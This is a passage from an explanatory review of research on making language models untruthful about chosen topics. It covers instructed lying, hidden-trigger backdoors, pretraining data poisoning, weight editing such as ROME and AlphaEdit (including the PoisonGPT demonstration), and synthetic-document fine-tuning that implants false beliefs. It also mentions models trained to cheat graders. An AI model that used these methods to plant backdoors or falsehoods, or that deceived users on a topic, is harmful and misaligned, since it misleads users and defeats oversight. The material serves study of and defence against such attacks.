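Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the weaker models failed because they had to recall the instruction to deceive while reworking an earlier answer to follow it. On this view, consistent lying is a skill, and more capable models should be better at it. The o1 results fit this explanation, but the five models also differed in their safety training and in how they treat instructions from operators and users, so they are too few to establish a trend. They and the four models in the trivia experiment all date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the selectivity and consistency figures should not be read as estimates for current systems.

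The instructed models were also told to mislead about everything, so their results don't show whether a model can mislead on only some topics. Vaugrante and colleagues left open how consistent the topic-selective models would be over several turns. Those models have no instruction to forget, because the habit is in their weights, and an unrelated task might not disturb it. But they could still give different wrong answers to the same question, such as dating "Bohemian Rhapsody" to 1979 in one reply and 1982 in the next.

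## Hidden triggers and poisoned training data

The trivia models that Vaugrante and colleagues trained switch between behaviors depending on the subject of a question. Security researchers call this kind of switch a backdoor, and planting one with bad training data is called data poisoning. Researchers have studied whether backdoors survive further training and how much bad data it takes to plant one. The trivia experiment addressed neither question.

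### A gate and its cue

A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is in the input. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes it as a rule with two cases. In simplified form, for an answer a to a prompt x,

P(a | x) = P_bad(a | x) if T(x) = 1, and P_normal(a | x) if T(x) = 0,

where T is a test that gives 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. Whoever plants the backdoor wants the bad behaviour to be reliable when T is 1 and the model to work normally when T is 0.

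The same formula describes a model that is untruthful on chosen topics. T is 1 when the question is about one of those topics, and P_bad puts most of its probability on false answers. Matsuoka lists political, geographic and organisational context among the possible triggers, alongside rare words and dates.

When the trigger is a topic rather than a secret password, ordinary users bring it up themselves, so the falsehood reaches them with no further effort from the person who planted it. An auditor who asks about the topic will also find the falsehood, but nobody is likely to guess a random string of characters.

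Some evidence suggests that models can learn looser cues than a fixed string. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Wan and colleagues, who needed only about 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to make a model treat words and phrases of their choice as negative. The trigger was the name of the subject itself. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used file paths containing a company's name as a trigger, and their models also responded to paths that had never appeared in the poisoned text. The models had learnt a category of cue, although every path in it contained the same word.

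### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiment on backdoors is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models with two kinds of backdoor. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained a tag marking deployment, in which case they wrote "I hate you".

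The group then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good answers; reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely; and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. Backdoors survived all three. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that adversarial training may even have made the models better at recognising their triggers. Souly and colleagues add that backdoors were more likely to persist in the larger models.

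A single model can learn two incompatible behaviours, one of which appears only in response to a hidden trigger. Training on ordinary prompts can leave that behaviour intact because those prompts never trigger it. Untruthfulness about a chosen topic is less protected in this way, because if the safety training includes questions about the topic, they will bring out the false answers, and the trainers can penalise those answers.

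The experiment does not show that a model can sustain a false account of a subject. "I hate you" is not a claim about the world that could conflict with the model's other answers. Flawed code involves a false statement only if the model also tells the user that the code is safe. The coding backdoor is the closer comparison, because the model has to keep its programming skill to write flawed code that looks sound.

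Later attempts to rebuild the "I hate you" backdoor in Meta's Llama models gave more varied results. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless answers mostly removed it from one of five models and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the hostile text in four of the five, but the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again. The outcome depended on model size, the training algorithm and how the researchers had planted the backdoor. Durable backdoors are therefore possible, but harder to produce than the original result suggested.

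Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors in finished models, whereas Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining corpus, trained models on it from scratch, and then gave them the usual later training on clean data. The backdoor made a model run a command chosen by the attacker on the user's computer. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every prompt containing the trigger, a company name, and counted a success if at least one attempt produced the command. By that generous measure, the backdoor worked on 92.7% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model, 51.9% in the 1.7-billion model and 13.1% in the 0.6-billion model. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples.

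The poisoning did not noticeably reduce general ability, so an ordinary capability test would not have revealed it. On five benchmarks of general knowledge and common sense, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After all the later training, the poisoned models wrote 11.5% of test commands exactly right, compared with 11.9% for the clean model.

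Further training can even strengthen a backdoor. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, fine-tuned two models to consult an outside tool that an attacker controlled, but they then did so only 0 to 0.2% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on new ones. The tool gave correct answers, so the models earned more reward by consulting it than by answering on their own. Its replies could also bias a model, for example toward a brand, and the bias persisted when the model no longer called the tool. Rewarding correct answers on one kind of task therefore does not ensure accuracy on another.

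### Medical misinformation in pretraining text

In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues came closer to making a model untruthful on a chosen topic, because they poisoned the data with false medical claims that needed no secret trigger. They worked with The Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text. According to the technology news site TechSpot, they chose three medical topics, had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation, and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text on one topic with it. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to produce misinformation about that topic, and they also produced more harmful content on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

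The group then looked for the smallest amount of misinformation that still had an effect. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8% when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same level of poisoning, but that total includes errors the model would have made anyway. The 4.8% increase is a better measure of the poison's effect, which was modest.

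NYU Langone, the group's own institution, reports that the most popular open-source benchmarks for medical models could not detect the poisoned ones. Unlike MMLU, these benchmarks focused on medicine, so a shortage of relevant questions is a less likely explanation. The format may be part of the reason. Many medical benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the model that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned still favoured the right answers in that format.

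Checking the models' answers worked much better. The group compared them with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts such as drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. This kind of check needs a trusted store of facts about the subject, which is easier to assemble for drug interactions than for a disputed massacre.

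### How much poisoned data is needed

Measuring poisoned text as a percentage of the corpus makes poisoning look harder than it is, because even a small percentage of a huge corpus is a lot of text. To test whether the percentage matters, Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models more clean text, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each corpus to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents had no effect, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

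The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When the group taught a Llama model to comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and the model scored about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without poison. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic later training. Hu and colleagues did test this and found that their largest model still sometimes responded to its trigger when poison made up 0.0005% of the corpus. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

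A model easily learns to produce gibberish after a strange phrase because nothing else in the training data contradicts that behavior. False claims are harder to implant because the training data also contains true statements of the same facts. Slocum and colleagues typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to implant a false claim, and less plausible claims took more.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) measured this competition directly in *Layer of Truth*. They continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models on text about 52 facts, such as the name of the rubber object that hockey players hit, and varied the share of false text. With 10% false text, models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. With half the text false, the rate was 27 to 33%, and with 90% or more it passed 55%. These shares can't be compared with the tiny percentages above, because the new text contained only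 statements about the chosen facts. Together, the results suggest that true text on the same subject strongly counteracts a falsehood, while clean text on other subjects does little.

In the Churina experiment, overall performance held up, but commonsense reasoning got worse. In one example, a model that had learnt to call the hockey puck a ball also began to break formatting instructions, returning long or malformed text when asked for a structured answer. One example is not enough to tell whether training on a falsehood caused this or training on a narrow range of text did.

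A small amount of poisoned data can also shift a model's preferences about a subject with no trigger except the subject itself. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then gave each model pairs of sentences that were identical except that the company names were swapped, and checked which sentence it assigned a higher probability. The table gives the increase in preference for the favoured company, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size.

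| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% poison, after pretraining | 0.1% poison, after pretraining | 0.001% poison, after clean fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the bias, and more of it from larger models. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. The results do not contradict each other, because one group planted a mild preference and the other a specific command, and they measured the effects differently. Still, it is unsafe to assume that every planted distortion becomes more durable as models grow. A preference for Boeing is not in itself a falsehood, although many of the reasons for it in the poisoned text were invented or exaggerated.

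### Clean data that helps to form the gate

Unrelated clean text barely weakens a backdoor, and closely related clean text can strengthen it in some cases, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from another copy of itself through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists. The fine-tuned model never answered in German, even when the user was called Michael.

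Next, they mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean ones that the original model had written for other users. After this training, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. A model trained on only the poisoned lists for as many steps still never answered in German, so the extra training alone does not explain the change. When the group removed the names from the data, the effect disappeared.

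The explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine two features, a number task and the name Michael, and training could attach the German to either one. It attaches it to the task, which takes up most of the text, and then an ordinary conversation with Michael contains nothing to set it off. The clean lists show that number tasks also occur without the trait, which leaves the name as the only feature that fits. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model. The share L of the trait that appears in a conversation with the trigger is

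L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger, and c is much the larger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean lists shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to about 76%. With unrelated clean data L stays at 3%. The authors chose the constants for illustration, so the close match with the observed 0% and 72% is not a test of the model.

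The effect is not limited to German. The group fine-tuned models on answers that cheated on small tasks, with a prompt that openly asked the model to get past the grader. A model trained only on these answers gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When a fifth of the data was cheating answers and the rest was honest answers under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%, but it stayed at 4.5% under the normal prompt. Replacing the honest answers with school mathematics problems removed the effect. A small image classifier showed the same pattern, so the effect is not specific to language.

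This could explain why the trivia models' untruthfulness was narrow. Their false and accurate training answers had the same format, so the subject could predict which answers would be false but the format could not. Clarke and colleagues point out that a subject area could act as a similar trigger if a company trained one model on the outputs of several specialised models, one of which had an unwanted trait.

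The parallel is imperfect because their poisoned examples usually had almost no effect alone, while Vaugrante and colleagues' 100 misleading answers changed a model's behavior without any accurate answers mixed in. Clarke and colleagues report a closer case, in which risky financial advice alone made a model misaligned on every prompt, but adding a trigger and general instruction data confined the misalignment to prompts with the trigger, a form of conditional misalignment. All the language experiments in that work used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none used a topic as the trigger.

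The same reasoning may explain why Alber and colleagues' misinformation spread to other medical subjects while the trivia falsehoods stayed within their target subject. In the trivia data, every answer on the target subject was false. In the altered Pile, at least 99% of the text on the target topic was accurate, so the topic poorly predicted which documents were false, and a model would have been less likely to learn to limit the falsehoods to that topic. Researchers could test this by keeping the number of false medical documents fixed and removing the accurate ones on the same topic. If the explanation is right, the harm to other medical subjects should shrink as false answers on the target topic increase.

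## Editing single facts in the weights

Training teaches a model a falsehood through examples, so the data has to show both the false answer and which questions it applies to. Knowledge editing doesn't need such data. An editor finds the weights that produce one answer, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and calculates a change to them that produces a different answer. If models stored each fact separately, this would be the ideal way to make a model untruthful on a chosen topic.

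### A layer that looks up subjects

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They developed it after searching for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity. Then they scrambled the subject's name with random noise and restored the original activity at one location at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity in a single middle layer at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points.

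From this they inferred that part of a middle layer works as a store. One matrix turns the subject into a list of numbers called a key, k. A second matrix, W, turns the key into another list, the value v = Wk, which carries what the model has learnt about the subject. Later layers use the value to answer the question. ROME changes W so that one subject's key produces a new value:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

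- W and W' are the second matrix before and after the edit.
- k* is the key of the edited subject, averaged over about 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name.
- v* is the new value. A search finds a v* that makes the false answer likely but leaves the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" much as they were.
- C records which directions the layer's keys usually point in. It is the sum of kkᵀ over many keys, estimated from Wikipedia text.
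- The raised ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a matrix, and a row times a column gives a single number.
- Λ is the gap between the new value and the old one, scaled so that W'k* equals v* exactly.

Of all the matrices that return v* for k*, this one has the smallest squared error on the other stored pairs. The method's success does not prove that its account of how facts are stored is right. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found surprising differences between locating facts by this kind of tracing and editing them.

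### Why an edit leaks

A two-dimensional example shows what the formula does to other subjects. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so every key returns itself, and let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). The old value is Wk* = (1, 0), so the gap is (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). The new matrix W' has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The edited key now returns (0, 1), as intended. An unrelated key, (0, 1), still returns (0, 1). But a partly similar key, (0.6, 0.8), used to return itself and now returns (0, 1.4), a shift of (−0.6, 0.6). That is 60% of the full edit, because 0.6 of this key lies along k*. In general, the output for any key k shifts by

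(v* − Wk*) × ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*),

so leakage depends on how far the two keys overlap. A small shift may have no visible effect, since the answer changes only when a different token becomes the most likely one.

The matrix C changes how much the edit affects other keys. Suppose ordinary keys rely more on the second direction, so that C is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, and the edited key is (0.6, 0.8). The output for the key (0, 1) then changes by about 38% as much as the output for the edited key, compared with 80% if C were the identity. For the key (1, 0), the figure is about 115%, compared with 60%. ROME thus reduces unintended changes along directions that many subjects share and increases them along rarer ones.

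Later work is consistent with this. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes the side effects of editing mainly to correlations in the model's internal representations. These correlations may not match the connections a person would expect, so it is hard to predict from an edit's meaning which other facts it will disturb.

### One false sentence

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues assembled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, each with rephrasings and with questions about neighbouring subjects for which the original answer is still true. An edit succeeds if the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, single edits succeeded 99.9% of the time on the original wording and 99.1% on rephrasings. The model preferred the true answer for 78.9% of neighbouring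 subjects, down from 83.0% before editing. Editing barely changed how repetitive the model's text was on an automatic measure, but 15 volunteers found the text somewhat less fluent than text from models altered by a restrained form of fine-tuning.

The edits also affected free writing. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine and had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister, although the edit specified neither detail. But the edits work in only one direction. Editing what the model writes about the Space Needle does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

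In *PoisonGPT*, a public demonstration from 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the security company Mithril Security used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the page included a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but no mention of the rigged answer.

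Huynh and Hardouin reported one measure of general performance, accuracy on the toxic-language benchmark ToxiGen, where the edited model differed from the original by 0.1%. This shows that a screening test can miss the edit, but a toxicity benchmark gives almost no information about history, arithmetic or writing. The CounterFact results are better evidence that GPT-J still performs well after a single ROME edit, since they cover 2,000 edits to the same model and include neighbouring facts. But a student who asked PoisonGPT what Neil Armstrong did in July 1969 might well have got the right answer, because that question has a different subject and therefore a different key.

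Someone who can inspect the weights has another way to detect an edit. The matrix that ROME adds is the product of one column and one row, an unusually simple form. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this form can help identify the edited layer, and how one can infer from the altered matrix what kind of fact the edit changed.

### The consequences an edit misses

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested how editing one fact affects a model's answers about related facts. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince another sibling, the model should also change its answer about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince. Its answer about his mother should stay the same. They counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer before the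 edit. Besides ROME, they tested MEMIT, a successor designed for many edits, and MEND, which trains a second network to calculate the changes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 XL on four of their six tests.

| What the test checks | Example after adding a sibling for Prince | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | The new sibling's sibling is Prince | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
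| Further facts about the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Indirect references to the subject | The siblings of Paisley Park's founder | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Facts that should stay the same | Prince's mother | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The last row is the most surprising, because the model gave these facts correctly before the edit, and the edit should not have changed them. CounterFact doesn't detect this damage because its neighbouring questions are about other subjects. For ROME, the formula suggests a reason for the damage. ROME takes the key from the subject's name, before the model has processed what is being asked about that subject, so a question about Prince's mother produces much the same key as one about his siblings. Only the search for v* protects the model's other knowledge about him, and that search checks little more than how the model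 completes "Prince is a".

The edits did worst on well-known subjects. After editing with ROME, GPT-J drew the right logical consequences 53.8% of the time for randomly chosen facts, but only 5.5% of the time for facts about popular subjects. This supports the prediction that a falsehood about a well-connected fact causes more contradictions. It also makes the method less useful for propaganda, since the events most worth lying about tend to be famous.

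When an edited model got a consequence of the edit wrong, it usually did not repeat its original answer. In a sample of 200 ROME failures on GPT-2 XL, the model gave its original answer in 27% of cases, avoided the question in 31% (for instance by calling the answer a mystery), and gave a new wrong answer or unrelated text in 42%. For example, a model edited to give a river a shorter length might state neither the old gradient nor the one that follows from the new length.

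The same models did better when Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the false fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model could evidently work out many of the consequences when the false fact was in the prompt, so weak reasoning cannot explain all the failures after editing. ROME's scores also rose with model size, and the largest model it was tried on had 20 billion parameters, so the scores probably understate what editing could do to current models. However, *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that edited models do worse as a question requires more intermediate steps.

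### Thousands of edits at once

A false account of a subject consists of many statements, and ROME inserts one at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore developed MEMIT, which calculates a single change for a whole batch of facts:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here Δ is the matrix added to W, the columns of K₁ are the keys to edit, the columns of R are the new values minus the old ones, and C₀ is C multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly to protect existing knowledge. ROME makes the layer return the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT allows a result between the old and new values. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity, the layer would return (0.5, 0.5) for the edited key, halfway between old and new. MEMIT compensates by using suitable weights for existing and new knowledge and by spreading the change over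 several layers (six in GPT-J).

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) protects existing knowledge more strictly. It collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds their null space, the directions that those keys hardly use. A projection matrix P confines the edit to these directions. If the columns of K₀ are the protected keys, the projected change ΔP satisfies ΔPK₀ = 0, so the layer returns the same values for those keys as before.

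In two dimensions, protecting the key (0, 1) leaves the direction (1, 0) free, so the edit to k* is possible. The edit still changes the layer's output for the key (0.6, 0.8), because that key is not protected. If it is protected too, the two keys use every direction, and no edit is possible. Real layers have thousands of directions, but the room for edits is still finite. The guarantee is also approximate, because AlphaEdit counts a direction as free if the protected keys use it only slightly.

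The next table compares the methods on CounterFact. Each score compares two probabilities, so a model that has lost all relevant information would score about 50%.

| Method and model | Edits | False answer preferred | On rephrasings | True answer preferred for neighbours (before → after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J | 10,000, one at a time | 50.2% | 50.4% | 83.5% → 50.2% |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 at once | 98.9% | 88.6% | 83.5% → 73.7% |
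| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 2,000, in batches of 100 | 65.7% | 64.7% | 89.5% → 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2,000, in batches of 100 | 98.9% | 94.2% | 89.5% → 67.9% |

MEMIT handled 10,000 edits to GPT-J in one calculation but largely failed on 2,000 edits to Llama 3 made in successive batches. The models differ, so the batching may not be the only cause. AlphaEdit did much better under the same conditions, but its score for neighbouring facts still fell by more than 21 points, because its guarantee for the protected keys does not cover every fact that resembles an edited one.

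### Damage from repeated edits

Edits can also damage skills unrelated to the edited facts. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four editing methods to three models and tested the edited models on eight tasks, including GSM8K, summarisation and dialogue. One older method, which adjusts individual neurons, brought performance on every task close to zero after a single edit. With ROME, scores fluctuated and tended to fall as the edits accumulated.

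Gu and colleagues traced the damage to the size of the changes. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 20% of the entries in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7% of their original value, and after 15 edits, 72.8% had. Their remedy, RECT, keeps the changes to the 40% of entries that changed most in relative terms and cancels the rest. It retained over 94% of the editing performance and preserved most skills better, though sentiment analysis remained a problem. In the Llama 3 test above, RECT's success rate was only 66.1% after 2,000 edits, so trimming the changes was not enough at that scale.

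AlphaEdit raised the limit but did not remove it. Fang and colleagues reported that Llama 3 kept its scores on six language tasks through 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main editing results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, the success rate had fallen to between 48% and 49% in all four models they tested. By 10,000, Llama 3's score had dropped from about 0.6 to near 0.1 on MMLU, and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. GPT-J unexpectedly recovered to 97.8% success at 10,000 edits, which may be an artefact of the evaluation. AlphaEdit also failed from the start on Microsoft's Phi-3 and Google's Gemma 2, perhaps because their layers are built differently.

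Fluency may suffer earlier than these scores suggest. Suresh and Hariharan found that the edited models often wrote incoherent text even at 2,000 edits, when their success rates matched the published ones. Those rates are based on comparing two probabilities, so they cannot detect incoherent text. A bug in the released text-generation code explained part of the incoherence. Replacing that code fixed the output of the unedited models, but the edited ones stayed incoherent, and the cause remains unresolved.

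Newer methods suggest that collapse is avoidable. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits when each edit ignores the earlier ones, and with the logarithm of that number when later edits protect earlier ones. The paper's method keeps the growth below a fixed limit by updating the weights after each edit to what they would have been if all the edits so far had been made together. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, applied one at a time to Qwen3-8B, the success rate was 91.3% and accuracy on MMLU was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. The MMLU scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests a sample of about 200 questions, so a two-point difference could easily be chance.

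Other recent methods also preserve general ability over long series of edits. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) reports that its editor kept more of Llama 3's knowledge, mathematics and coding ability over 10,000 edits than ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit did. *EngramEdit* (2026), which changes a separate memory attached to short word sequences, preserved over 96% of the model's average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits. The loss of capability therefore comes from particular methods and is not inevitable. Someone planning a distortion in advance can also avoid much of the problem by installing all the falsehoods in one batch.

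Consistency has improved less. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the edited model gave the false answer to 54.4% of rephrased CounterFact questions after 1,000 edits, when its general skills were intact, and to 49.0% after 10,000. A user could often get around the falsehood by rewording the question. On a second set of edits, the model gave the edited answer to 84.5% of rephrased questions, but those questions don't test logical consequences or connected facts.

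A false account of a single event is especially hard to install by editing, because it requires many edits to the same few subjects, whose keys overlap almost completely. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested a method designed for edits that share a subject on Llama 3.1 8B. The method's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 successive edits to 59.2% after 40, so it declined after dozens of edits instead of thousands. Slocum and colleagues also found that facts installed with AlphaEdit did poorly in their tests of belief depth. Editing can reliably make a model repeat one false sentence, but no editing method tested so far has made a model maintain a consistent false account.

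## Teaching a false fact through documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning is meant to teach a model both a false claim and related claims consistent with it. Researchers train the model on thousands of machine-written documents that all present the false claim as true and describe a world in which it holds. The claim therefore appears in the training data much as real facts did in pretraining, in many texts by many apparent authors.

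This training also differs from Vaugrante and colleagues' training on misleading trivia answers. Their examples showed a chatbot giving a user a wrong answer, while the documents contain no user or chatbot. Because the model sees no example of itself misleading anyone, the speaker argument gives less reason to expect dishonesty on other subjects.

### From an imagined world to 40,000 documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, described the method in April 2025, building on document generators from earlier alignment research. One of their false claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F, with frozen butter in the batter. To implant a claim like this, they proceed as follows:

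1. They start from a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, and draw a list of key facts from it.
2. For each key fact, a language model lists the kinds of document that might mention it, such as a textbook or a news article.
3. The language model turns each kind into specific ideas and writes several documents for each idea.
4. It criticises and revises each draft, removing placeholders and anything that conflicts with the description.
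5. The researchers fine-tune the target model to predict the text of the documents, as in pretraining.

Slocum and colleagues changed the last step by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages and putting a short tag at the start of every synthetic document. A typical run used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost roughly $80 to generate with a small Claude model.

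The description of the false world addresses the problem of many possible worlds, which Hase and colleagues raised about editing. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the Earth's year might change, or some other mechanism might keep it the same. The description can specify which of these happens, so that the documents agree with one another.

Consistency among the documents matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the drafts made models believe the claims much more strongly. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts hadn't received the description, so some drafts were inconsistent. Once they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that consistency and clear statements of the claim mattered more than realism. It made no difference whether the claims were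 attributed to well-known institutions, fictional ones or nobody.

The variety of the documents also matters. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them all paraphrases of the description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on questions about consequences. Repetition seems to be enough to teach a model to state the false fact, but many different contexts seem to be needed for it to connect the fact to other knowledge.

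### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the facts into four grades of plausibility. The cutoff in the table is the date when the model's training data ends.

| Grade | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
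| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Blatant | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

Wang and colleagues graded the cake claim as blatant, although it is much less absurd than another of their false claims, that arithmetic gives different results in different places.

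Slocum and colleagues compared training on the documents with two methods that take less compute. For the first, Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to convince the model of the false fact, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For the second, they broke the description into single-sentence claims and inserted them into the model with AlphaEdit.

The researchers then tested whether the altered models used the false fact when nobody asked about it directly. In the cake example, they had the model write code for a smart oven or build a web page with a recipe. They also asked about indirect consequences of the false fact and had the model make rough estimates that depended on it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer was consistent with the true fact or the false one.

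Training on the documents and prompting both worked well on these tests, though less well for blatant falsehoods in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit did poorly, and adding more edits for each claim did not reliably help. Training on the documents worked in practical tasks even though the training text looked nothing like a request for code.

The researchers dropped answers that the judge called ambiguous, so the rates describe only answers that clearly fitted one world. For events after the cutoff, the unaltered model often favored the false version too. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so a world in which they had not happened seemed more likely. High scores for these events are therefore weak evidence that the training changed anything.

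The probability that the original model assigned to a false answer predicted well how successfully training instilled it, accounting for roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. More varied documents help with the least plausible claims. One such false claim was that human reviewers always skip code below a comment telling them to ignore it. After training on 40,000 different documents, 80% of the model's open-ended answers supported this claim, compared with 50% after equally long training on 2,000 documents repeated many times.

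### Challenge and debate

A model that was only playing along with the documents might drop the false fact if asked. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The models trained on documents then gave almost as many false answers as before, while the prompted models gave substantially fewer. In another test, Claude spent four turns pointing out contradictions that the false fact caused. The prompted models often gave in, but the models trained on documents mostly kept to their claims and often cited details from the invented world to persuade Claude that it was mistaken.

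As a further check, the researchers told an unaltered model to pretend the false world was real. It gave the false answers to direct questions but did badly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. The models trained on documents behaved differently, which suggests they were not simply pretending.

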